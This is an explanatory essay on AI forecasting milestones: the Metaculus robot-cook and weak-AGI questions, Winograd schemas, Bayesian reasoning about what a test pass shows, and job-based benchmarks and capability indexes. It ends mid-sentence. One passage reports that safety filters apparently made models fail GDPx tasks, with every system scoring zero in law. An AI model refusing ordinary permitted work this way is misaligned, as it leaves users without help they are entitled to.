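# The robot cook and the Winograd schema as forecasting milestones for general AI

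## The two questions and the terms on which they are settled

Forecasting platforms are websites where people put probabilities on future events and earn scores once the outcome is clear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is one of their most popular subjects. The term loosely means a machine with general competence, one that can handle a wide and open-ended range of tasks about as reliably as a person does. There is no agreed test for that, so people who write forecasting questions have tended to pick a concrete task and ask whether, or when, AI will do it. The task in such a milestone question is a measurable proxy for general competence, which nobody can measure directly.

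Two of the best-known milestone questions are on Metaculus, a platform co-founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. For the cook question, forecasters give the probability that before 2030 an AI will be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. For the weak AGI question, they estimate the date of the first "weakly general" AI system, which must pass four tests, including one made up of pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas. Readers often take the answers as forecasts of general AI, and journalists cite them as such. Whether they should depends first on what the forecasters are predicting, which is defined in a few paragraphs of written conditions.

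### How the platforms work

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus, submit a probability on a question, and change it as often as they like until the question closes. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that forecasters don't buy shares or stake money. They earn points for accuracy, which count toward public leaderboards, and some tournaments pay cash prizes.

The number at the top of a question page is the community prediction. Metaculus computes it as the median of users' forecasts, giving recent forecasts more weight. Suppose three people have just forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. The community prediction is 60%, while the ordinary average is about 53%. If the lowest forecast fell from 20% to 1%, the community prediction would stay at 60%. Metaculus uses a median so that a few extreme forecasts cannot move the result far. For a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over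 a range of dates, and the page shows the date before which the combined forecast places half of the probability.

Manifold, another platform, is a prediction market that uses a play currency called mana, which users cannot turn into cash. According to Manifold, a user who expects an event buys "yes" shares, each of which pays one mana if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 0.75 mana therefore implies a probability of 75%. Someone who believes the true chance is 60% when the price is 0.50 can expect to gain 0.10 mana per share, and their buying pushes the price up. Traders who risk more mana move the price further, whereas Metaculus users cannot give their forecasts more weight in this way. The creator of a Manifold market settles it and may use their own judgement, while only administrators can settle a Metaculus question.

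Both kinds of platform need resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide a question's outcome. Metaculus, which compares these criteria to a legal contract, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether a collapse had happened. It recommends asking instead for the country's score in a named report for a named year. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. The community prediction also becomes less useful to people who only read the forecast, because it combines answers to two different questions.

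Because the criteria are treated like a contract, administrators follow their text whenever they can, even if a question's background section conflicts with it. They resolve a question as "Ambiguous" if the facts remain unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but the wording does not cover them. Nobody receives a score in either case. A question's title is in effect a label, so someone who reads only the title of the cook question does not know what the percentage under it refers to.

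### Marcus's letter and the five tasks

The cook question grew out of an argument on Twitter. At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely be here by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the methods behind current AI, replied with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, which argued that seven years might well be too short. His main reason was what he called the long tail. Systems that learn from large amounts of data do well on common situations, for which data are plentiful, and badly on rare ones, so a demonstration in common situations makes the whole problem look easier than it is. He applied this to household robots, writing that roads are much alike from town to town but every home is different and has its own safety risks, so a general-purpose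 domestic robot would need far more intelligence than a self-driving car.

Marcus also wanted to bet, and a bet needs terms. He took AGI to mean a flexible, general intelligence that is at least as resourceful and reliable as the human kind. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said he was happy with that definition, but it gives two bettors no way of telling who has won. So Marcus adapted a list that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had just written at the request of someone working with Metaculus. The list has five tasks that, Marcus predicted, AI would still be unable to do in 2029. He put them in order, from the easiest for most people to those that take a high degree of expertise:

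1. Watch a film and give an accurate account of what is going on, including who the characters are and what moves them.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive, going beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or in exchanges with a non-expert user, where gluing existing libraries together does not count.
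5. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Marcus described the cooking task as an extension of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's benchmark, which requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

Under the letter's terms, Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five, and Marcus would win otherwise. Marcus argued that one or two successes would not justify the word "general". In June 2024 he clarified that a single system has to do all three, since three separate systems would not count as general. The original stake was 100,000 dollars. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched it within hours and others followed. By 3 June 2022 the pool had reached 500,000 dollars, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022).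 Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the wager on the foundation's website. Musk had still not replied a week after the letter, so no bet had been made.

That same June, Matthew Barnett, a Metaculus user, turned all five tasks into forecasting questions on the site, as Scott Alexander reported on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. This changed the tasks in two ways. First, Marcus's letter requires one system to do three of the tasks, but each Metaculus question is settled separately, so a robot that only cooks would be enough for the cook question. Second, the cook question needed more precise terms, because Marcus had written only one line about cooking, with no number in it, and people would have argued over "competent" and "arbitrary" at the first demonstration.

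### What the robot cook has to do

The criteria in Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* replace both words with thresholds. A user copied them in full for a mirror market, Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, which will adopt whatever result Metaculus announces. The question resolves positively if, before 1 January 2030, somebody publicly and credibly demonstrates a robot that meets all the following conditions.

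The robot must cook in at least three ordinary kitchens that it did not see during training. A purpose-built cell with every ingredient in a fixed dispenser does not count. The robot may spend time learning where things are and how to use them, as a new human cook would, but no more than one week of running time.

The robot must prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes from an ordinary cookbook. A dish counts as non-trivial if it combines at least three ingredients and takes more preparation than putting them on a plate and microwaving them. This is a low bar for any one dish, since an omelette with cheese and herbs would seem to meet it.

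The robot must not fail more than 1% of the time. A failure is anything that keeps it from producing the intended dish in an edible and familiar form, whether that is a dropped pan, a misread recipe or a dead battery.

The robot must also finish within 130% of the average time a professional cook would take for the same meal, so it gets 52 minutes for a meal that takes a professional 40. Barnett says this limit is meant to keep food from arriving unintentionally cold or stale. If nobody has data on professional times, forecasters on the site are to ask professional cooks for their best judgement.

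Finally, Metaculus administrators use their discretion in deciding whether a candidate robot has met the conditions. They may need a good deal of it, mostly because the criteria set a minimum of twenty dishes but no number of attempts over which to measure the 1% failure rate. A robot that spoils one dish in twenty, five times the permitted rate, would still cook twenty dishes without a failure about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). A flawless run of twenty is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is 1% or lower. To show that with the usual 95% confidence, a robot would need 299 successful dishes in a row, because 0.99 to the power of *n* first drops below 0.05 at *n* = 299. An administrator could accept a flawless run of twenty based on the observed rate, but would need a trial some fifteen times as long for good evidence about the underlying rate.

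It is also unclear whether the robot has to cook twenty dishes in each kitchen or twenty in all. The main criteria do not mention teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance, although the title refers to an AI and any sensible reading would exclude teleoperation. (Metaculus has further fine print on its own page.) One good demonstration is enough, and nobody has to sell the robot, make it cheap, or put it to work in a restaurant.

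### Winograd schemas and the weak AGI question

The weak AGI question is two years older than the cook question and has nothing to do with Marcus's bet. Its most unusual ingredient needs some explanation. Consider this sentence:

*The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.*

Hardly any reader has to stop and think about who "they" are. It was the councilmen who feared violence. Now change one word:

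*The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they advocated violence.*

This time "they" are the demonstrators. The example comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used it in the early 1970s to show how much a reader has to know to understand a simple sentence. Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, later proposed a collection of such pairs as a test for machines and named them after Winograd.

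The pair is a schema because its two sentences differ only in a word or two, and that change reverses what the pronoun refers to. Both candidates are plural nouns that "they" could stand for, and the grammar is the same in both versions, so grammar cannot determine the answer. A program with a crude rule, such as always choosing the subject of the sentence, gets one version right and the other wrong, so it scores 50% over the pair, no better than chance. The designers hoped that a machine would need to know something about the world to get both right, such as that town councils worry about public order and may turn away people who call for violence.

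Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put the weak AGI question to the Metaculus forecasters on 18 January of that year. (An earlier version of the title had "Artificial General Intelligence" where the present one has "weakly general AI".) Anthony required a single software system that meets four conditions, each of which a typical college-educated person could easily complete:

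- It can reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind, with a silver medal on offer for a program that judges could not tell from a person in text alone. Metaculus administrators have since interpreted the condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. They pointed out that judges in past contests had put Winograd schemas to the chatbots.
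- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge. WinoGrande, a large collection of similar problems from 2019, would do, and so would any comparable set on which people score 90% or more.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of a standard SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that meant a score of 600 out of 800. The system has to work from images of the exam pages alone. (An earlier wording also capped the number of SAT exams in the training data.)
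- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen image and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play. The game is notoriously hard for learning programs because a player has to do many things correctly before earning any points.

The system must also be "unified" across all four tests. *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), Our World in Data's republished copy of the question, explains that the system must be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd schema, or report in words on its progress during the game and name the objects on the screen. Anthony added that he wanted to exclude a bundle of specialised programs, each built for one of the tests and combined behind a common interface, and did not mean this as a separate test of introspection.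 How much integration is enough remains a matter of judgement, so it is unclear whether a chatbot that calls a separate game-playing program and then describes the result would pass.

The weak AGI question is conjunctive, meaning that it resolves positively only when several conditions are all met. Meeting three and narrowly missing another is not enough, and the resolution date is the date the last condition is met. The cook question is also conjunctive, but in a narrower sense, because its conditions on kitchens, dishes, failures and speed all concern one activity.

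The two questions have quite different standards of proof. A robot cook has to perform in public. Weak AGI can be established either by a direct demonstration or by a confident and credible statement from the developers that an existing system can meet the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The answer is then the date when somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities in a talk, paper or press release, not the date of the vote. A future ruling could therefore, in principle, set the answer to a date that has already passed, for a system that is public today but that nobody has yet put through all four tests.

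### The latest forecasts

The latest community prediction for the weak AGI question is 3 September 2027, from about 1,800 forecasters. The middle half of the probability runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. These figures come from a 2026 Metaculus listing. Its exact date is uncertain, but it must be later than 15 May because it includes a question about Italian gas storage that had already resolved on data for that day.

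The cook question has no comparably recent figure. On 21 December 2024, Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* had a median of 26% from 308 forecasters, with the middle half of forecasts between 12% and 54%. A reading that Metaculus appears to have published in September 2025 has the same median but only 302 forecasters, so it is probably older than its label. Its mean is 33.5%, which suggests that a minority of users gave much higher forecasts than the rest. Traders on the mirror market at Manifold put the chance at 24% in mid-September 2025.

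The same community considered some of Marcus's other tasks much easier. In October 2024, when the cook question was at 27%, the page with Barnett's question also listed 88% for the bug-free code, 83% for the mathematical proofs, and 96% for more than two of the five tasks being completed before 2030. Forecasters were nearly certain that AI would reach Marcus's threshold of three tasks, and most did not expect it to need the cook task to do so.

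## The case for judging general competence by concrete tasks

People can argue about AGI for years without anyone being proved wrong, because they have not agreed on what would count as AGI. Marcus told Musk that such vagueness was bad for both of them. He complained that Musk, who said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away, had said much the same nearly every year since. A forecast of AGI by 2029 would be even easier to defend afterwards, because the forecaster could pick the most impressive system of the day and say he had meant that.

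Vagueness also protects sceptics, because someone who thinks that machines do not really understand anything can find a reason to dismiss each new one. Marcus gave up that defence when he wrote down his five tasks. If AI does three of them in time, he loses, and he cannot then say that cooking or reading novels never took much intelligence. On this view, both sides must accept a task in advance and outsiders must be able to see whether the machine has done it, but the task does not have to capture everything that people mean by intelligence.

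In 1950, Alan Turing thought the argument over whether machines can think was pointless, so he asked instead whether a machine could behave in a way that we would say required thought in a person. He chose conversation as the behaviour to test. Most people who have since proposed concrete tasks agree with judging machines by their behaviour and dispute only his choice of conversation.

### Why the kitchen has to be arbitrary

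Marcus's choice of tasks follows from his argument about the long tail of rare events, for which his standard example is the driverless car. In 2016 he said that such cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled with snow, rain or anything they had not seen before. One achievement of Google's car project in late 2015 was getting its systems to recognise leaves. By 2022 he had a better example, a Tesla that drove into a parked jet worth three million dollars when its owner "summoned" it across a mostly empty airport. People have seldom driven near jets either, but they have many ways of reasoning from incomplete information and can work out what to do. Marcus thought that nobody yet had a robust solution and that the field would need ideas beyond learning from ever more data, but he did not think the problem was unsolvable.

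If he is right, a test of common situations is nearly useless, because a flexible system and one that has merely seen many examples will both do well on it. The test has to include things the builders could not prepare for, which is why the kitchen has to be "arbitrary". A robot that makes a good risotto in its own laboratory may fail in a stranger's kitchen, where the drawer sticks, the salt is in an unlabelled jar and the hob has a child lock.

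Rare events could matter a lot under the cook question's 1% limit on failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a dish takes 50 steps and one step in 200 involves something the robot has never encountered. A robot that does every familiar step perfectly but fails at every unfamiliar one would finish only 78% of its dishes (0.995 to the power of 50). To stay within the limit, it would also have to handle about 96% of the unfamiliar steps. The failure limit therefore tests flexibility as much as the unfamiliar kitchens do. The kitchens alone are a weaker test because the question requires only three. A robot that could cook in just 80% of homes would succeed in three randomly chosen ones about half of the time.

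### What Wozniak said about coffee

The coffee benchmark that Marcus extended may not have been Wozniak's own idea. The Wikipedia article *Artificial general intelligence* says he proposed it as a test for machines. An older Foresight Institute post, *AGI Roadmap meeting*, says instead that Wozniak had remarked in an interview a few years earlier that no robot would ever make coffee in a stranger's home. The post's writer, who had just attended a workshop at the University of Tennessee on milestones for AGI, turned this remark into a test, gave it rules, and named it after Wozniak. By this account the benchmark, like Marcus's list, started as a sceptic's example of what machines would not do.

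Wozniak later sounded more hopeful. At a Chicago trade show in March 2015, he told a journalist that he expected humanoid robots to become common in homes and factories in the near future. He also challenged entrepreneurs to build one that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee (Weber, 2015, *What Does 'The Woz' Want?*), though he does not seem to have said that success would amount to general intelligence. He came to share Marcus's view of cars. Fortune (2019) quotes him as saying that the industry had misled the public into expecting a car that could work out what to do about something it had not seen before, as a human can.

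The rules in the Foresight post are stricter than the one-line version. The robot starts at the front door of a typical home. It has to knock or ring, explain itself to the householder, find the kitchen and the coffee things, make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's builders and no special knowledge of AI. The robot may ask questions, and will have to, but nobody may help it physically. Unlike the robot in the cook question, it does not get a week to learn its way around.

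According to the post, the task is hard less because of any one skill than because the robot must combine vision, speech, planning and handling for one purpose. In most AI research, people define the problem for the machine, but here the robot has to find the problems as well as solve them. The post concedes that builders could give the robot a database of every coffee maker ever sold, but they could not write out the arm movements for each one in advance, because worktops, containers and cups vary too much.

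The post also argues that the only economical way to do the task is to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. Engineers could program most of the skills by hand, but if they only wanted coffee, it would be far cheaper to build a coffee maker into the robot. This argument is persuasive for companies that want to sell robots, but less so for a company that wants to be the first to pass a famous test, which might accept a loss on a robot that only makes coffee. The cook question is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem because the company would have to prepare its robot for twenty dishes instead of one drink.

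### Levesque's replacement for the Turing test

Levesque proposed Winograd schemas in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, and Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern made the fuller case in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* in 2012. They agreed with Turing that typed English was a good enough medium for showing intelligence, but they objected to free conversation. A machine that is asked how tall it is, or what its parents are like, has to invent a false identity, and nobody wants to measure skill at inventing one. The Loebner Prize transcripts were full of puns, quotations and emotional outbursts, with hardly any direct answers, and judges had only five minutes to get past them. Even after a long conversation, two judges could read the same transcript and disagree.

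In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a sarcastic 13-year-old boy from Odessa, convinced ten out of thirty judges that it was human after five-minute conversations, according to Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it replied that the number was somewhere between two and four. Marcus recounts this exchange in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* and argues that the way to win Turing's game is to avoid the questions.

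Levesque and his co-authors wanted a test that covered a broad range of English sentences, that any adult native speaker would find easy, and that needed no expert to mark it. They also wanted a test that we would say people need thought to pass. They considered the captcha, the distorted digits that websites ask visitors to read. People pass it easily and the marking is objective, but a program trained on enormous numbers of distorted digits might do just as well, and its success would not be evidence of thinking in general. They wanted questions that were as easy to mark as a captcha but covered nearly as wide a range of subjects as a conversation.

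The designers' simplest example is *The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.* Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. A program asked what "it" refers to has only two answers to choose from, so it cannot dodge the question with a joke. The designers also thought word statistics would be of little help, and they called such a test "Google-proof". The special word and its replacement tend to appear near the same words, so a program that counts which words occur near each other would have little reason to change its answer when the right answer changes.

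Not every pair of sentences meets this standard. *The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant* is a bad question, even though replacing "pregnant" with "carcinogenic" reverses the answer. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. A sentence about a racing car zooming past a school bus because "it" was going so fast is nearly as bad, because texts associate racing cars with speed, so the designers changed the car to a delivery truck. They also had to avoid sentences that people find ambiguous, such as one in which Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner, since either man could have won.

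Marking needs no judgement, so a computer can choose one sentence from each pair at random and check the answers. Levesque and colleagues suggested that 50 questions, which would take a person about 25 minutes, would be enough to rule out guessing. Fifty is more than enough, since the chance of getting at least 45 right by tossing a coin is about one in 475 million.

Researchers who worked on common-sense reasoning took up the idea at a symposium in Cyprus in 2013. Charles Ortiz, one of the contest's organisers, told IEEE Spectrum that they were looking for a good problem for gauging progress in AI. The contest rules made "easy for people" measurable by having at least three adults try every question beforehand and requiring each of them to get at least 90% of the set right. A program needed to score at least 90% and come within three percentage points of the level of agreement among the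 human testers. If people agreed on 95% of the answers, the program would need 92%.

The weak point was always the claim about statistics. Morgenstern and colleagues promised only that the questions would be Google-proof "to the extent possible", and Levesque and colleagues were not quite consistent about what should happen if some were not. They wrote that they would accept it if statistical methods worked better than explicit knowledge, but also that a program using statistics alone would go against the spirit of the test. The contest's rules could not settle that question, which became pressing when language models trained on large bodies of text reached about 90%.

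### A contest with several events

In 2014 Marcus responded to the Goostman affair by proposing his own test, in which a program would watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it. Eight years later he reused the idea as the first of his five tasks for Musk. Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, suggested that they put the test into practice, and the roboticist Manuela Veloso joined them. They first looked for a single test to replace Turing's, but soon gave this up, reasoning that intelligence, like athletic ability, has no single test. In January 2015 they brought together about 50 researchers in Austin, Texas, who settled on a competition with several events.

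Winograd schemas would be one event, and another would test understanding of images, video, sound and text. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI suggested giving machines the standardised exams that schoolchildren take. Ortiz proposed a construction challenge in which a robot would build something from a pile of parts by following spoken, written and illustrated instructions, much as people assemble flat-pack furniture. The robot would then explain what it had done. By 2017, researchers at IBM were working on the "I-Athlon", a set of largely automated tests that would produce an overall score without human judges.

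The proposed tests trade ease of use against resistance to cheating. School exams are plentiful and easy to run, but they are less Google-proof than Winograd schemas, and a good mark does not necessarily show real intelligence. Ortiz could not see how anyone would cheat at the construction challenge, but it would be slow and laborious to run. Moving it into a simulation would remove the slips and breezes that make real objects hard to handle, as Scientific American noted. The Winograd condition is easier to test than the cook question.

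The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who also took part in the Austin discussions, developed principles for awarding prizes in such contests. Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* lists them. One is that judges should follow the spirit of the rules rather than the letter, so that they can refuse the prize to an entrant who has found a loophole. Metaculus administrators rightly follow the text wherever they can, because forecasters have relied on it. A task that would work well as a prize may therefore work less well as a milestone question, unless the question's writer anticipates the loopholes.

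### Tasks as hard as AI itself

One argument for concrete tasks would make a contest unnecessary, because solving a single problem would be enough. Some researchers call certain problems "AI-complete", meaning that they are at least as hard as AI in general. According to Cohn, a solution to such a problem could be used to solve any other challenge in AI. The usual example is understanding ordinary language, and Winograd's sentence about the councilmen shows why people believed it was AI-complete. He chose the sentence as a test for machine translation because French has a masculine and a feminine word for "they", and a translator cannot choose between them without working out who feared violence. That requires some understanding of town politics, and other sentences would require an understanding of medicine, luggage or marriage.

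The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", according to LessWrong. NP is a large class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fixed procedure can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it, so a fast method for solving that problem would give a fast method for solving them all. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how the translation works.

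There is no comparable proof for AI-complete problems. Nobody knows how to translate a tax return or a geometry theorem into a cooking task that a robot cook could solve. Some people have attempted a mathematical definition, but the term is mostly used to mean that a problem seems extremely hard. Calling cooking AI-complete is therefore a conjecture that no system without general competence could do it. This may well be true of some tasks, but the difficulty people have had in automating a task so far is not enough to establish it.

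### When a pass is evidence

The case for milestone tasks requires only that a system with general competence be much more likely to pass than one without it, which is a weaker condition than AI-completeness. Bayes' rule gives how much more likely it must be.

Let G stand for "this system has general competence", and write P(pass | G) for the probability that it passes if G is true. The probability that the system is generally competent and also passes can be worked out in two ways:

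P(pass | G) × P(G) = P(G | pass) × P(pass)

Dividing both sides by P(pass) gives the quantity of interest, the probability of general competence once the system has passed:

P(G | pass) = P(pass | G) × P(G) / P(pass)

Some of the systems that pass are generally competent and some are not, so P(pass) is the sum of two parts:

P(pass) = P(pass | G) × P(G) + P(pass | not G) × P(not G)

Suppose a forecaster thinks before the test that a new system has a 10% chance of being generally competent, and that a generally competent system would pass 95% of the time and any other system 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 are competent and 95 of these pass. Of the other 900, 45 pass. Competent systems therefore account for 95 of the 140 passes, so a pass raises the probability from 10% to about 68%.

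Now suppose that other systems pass 50% of the time, perhaps because builders have found a way to train specialists for the test. The competent systems do as well as before, but 450 of the others now pass too. Only 95 of the 545 passes are by competent systems, so a pass raises the probability that a system is competent to just 17%. The task has not changed, and it may be as hard as ever for a machine not trained for it.

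The likelihood ratio, P(pass | G) divided by P(pass | not G), is 19 in the first case and 1.9 in the second. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 19 times that is 19 to 9, or 68% again. If a task were AI-complete, P(pass | not G) would be zero, and a single pass would raise any nonzero probability of G to 100%.

Most of the design work on Winograd schemas went into reducing P(pass | not G). The special word, the ban on pairs like the women and the pills, and the random choice of sentence are all meant to make a program without understanding fail. Levesque and colleagues also stated their strongest claim as a probability, that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense. They preferred to defend the weaker claim that it is behaving in a way that we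 would say shows thinking in people. By Bayes' rule, the strong claim depends both on how well the test is designed and on how likely the machine was to be able to think before it took the test, which most people in 2012 would have considered very unlikely.

The effect of a failure has to be calculated separately from the effect of a pass. In the first example, a failure is exactly as informative as a pass, because competent systems fail as rarely as other systems pass. A failure divides the odds that the system is competent by 19, which lowers the probability from 10% to 0.6%. Suppose instead that only 20% of competent systems would pass, because most would have clumsy hands, and that 1% of other systems would pass. A pass is then about as informative as in the first example, but a failure lowers the probability only from 10% to 8.2%.

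| Competent systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Probability of competence after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 50% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 1% | 69% | 8.2% |

The two milestone tasks could mislead in different ways. A generally competent system that reads English should have no trouble with Winograd schemas, such as the one about a trophy and a suitcase, so failing them would be strong evidence against general competence. It is less clear what passing them would show. The robot cook may have the opposite problem. Few people would expect a robot without much flexibility to cook twenty dishes in strangers' kitchens, but a robot could fail for reasons unrelated to how flexibly it can think, such as a dead battery.

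## The case for measuring jobs and broad performance instead

Critics of milestone questions object that hardly anyone needs to know whether a machine is generally competent. Employers, workers and governments want to know how much human work AI can do, and performance on a single task indicates that only if the task is about as hard for AI as the rest of the work.

OpenAI's figures show how much depends on the choice of task. The company tracks how often its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, complete the work its researchers give them. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model but only 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Depending on which task they had chosen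 as a milestone, a forecaster might have concluded that agents could do most of a researcher's work or little of it. Both tasks come from the same department of one company, whereas cooking and pronoun puzzles are much further from most office work.

Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at the research institute Epoch AI, doesn't find the term AGI very useful. He argued on the institute's podcast that AI's abilities are so uneven that it could have huge effects on the economy before it can do everything people can, so researchers should decide which capabilities matter most and measure those. He also doubted that AI would have had much impact if it had stopped improving once it could solve Winograd schemas, one of the four tests in the weak AGI question.

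### Definitions by occupation

The most direct alternative is to define AGI by the work it can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't specify how much work counts as "most" or which humans the systems have to outperform.

A far more exact definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts, the general public, and superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to meet two conditions:

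- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The system must therefore beat someone who is better than nine in ten of their colleagues, whether they are an accountant, a judge or a translator. It may still cost more than that person.

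The institute ran the survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates are conditional, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%, half of 80%. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. The Metaculus date for weak AGI, September 2027, is more than two decades before the experts' 2050. Different people made the two forecasts, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, since a system can pass a college entrance exam without being a better lawyer than most lawyers.

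The institute's definition is much closer to what employers want to know, but it is very hard to verify. Nobody has measured what a 90th-percentile archivist or probation officer achieved in 2025, and nobody is likely to test a machine in every occupation. The institute avoids this problem by asking whether a majority of its panel will agree, so its forecasters are predicting the opinion of other experts. The word "every" is also a problem, because a system that surpassed professionals in all but one of these occupations would not count, even though it could do nearly all office work.

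Tests made from samples of real work give a percentage score, so they can measure progress before AI can do every occupation. But the score depends heavily on the sample. OpenAI's GDPval consists of self-contained tasks from many kinds of digital work. The AI gets the documents it needs and usually has to produce another document. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, said on the podcast that GDPval was close to saturated, meaning the best systems were near the top score. Adamczewski pointed out that productivity statistics did not seem to reflect this.

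On 2 November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis announced GDPx, which it hopes will replace GDPval. Its tasks cover eleven fields and have a time limit of eight hours, and in the finance tasks an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), an article on a Turkish technology site, reports that the best system, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the GDPx tasks and that every system scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis attributes part of the low scores to safety filters. When the fields in which the filters intervened are excluded, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first. GDPval and GDPx were both made to find out what AI can do in a job, yet they give nearly opposite impressions, so the critics' complaint about arbitrary choices applies to their own tests as well.

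### Combined indexes

If any one test is arbitrary, combining many seems sensible. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its mid-2026 version combined 41 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI says it built the index mainly because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A benchmark that was too hard for every model in 2023 may be too easy for every model in 2026, so no single benchmark can track progress over the whole period.

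The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its index value), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all three from a large table of scores. A model gets a higher value for doing well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Epoch can estimate capability and difficulty together because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

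Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched it.

Epoch AI's index is "saturation-proof", as Epoch calls it, only as long as people keep adding harder benchmarks. Epoch gives the ARC-AGI benchmark a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. By the formula, a model at 174 should score 99.8% on it and a model at 184 should score 99.97%. The benchmark hardly distinguishes the two, although the 10-point gap between them is half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At the top of the scale, the index therefore depends on the few benchmarks that the best models still find difficult. If a tenth of the official answers in one of those benchmarks are wrong, a perfect model scores about 90%, and the formula treats the missing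 tenth as difficulty. In October 2026 Epoch announced an initiative to audit benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The index shows a change of pace much better than a yes-or-no question does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's own version of the index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Someone watching only the cook question could have missed this acceleration.

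The index places models relative to one another, though, and does not measure how much human work AI can do. A ten-point gain does not correspond to any number of jobs or hours.

### Task length

METR's time horizon does use human hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

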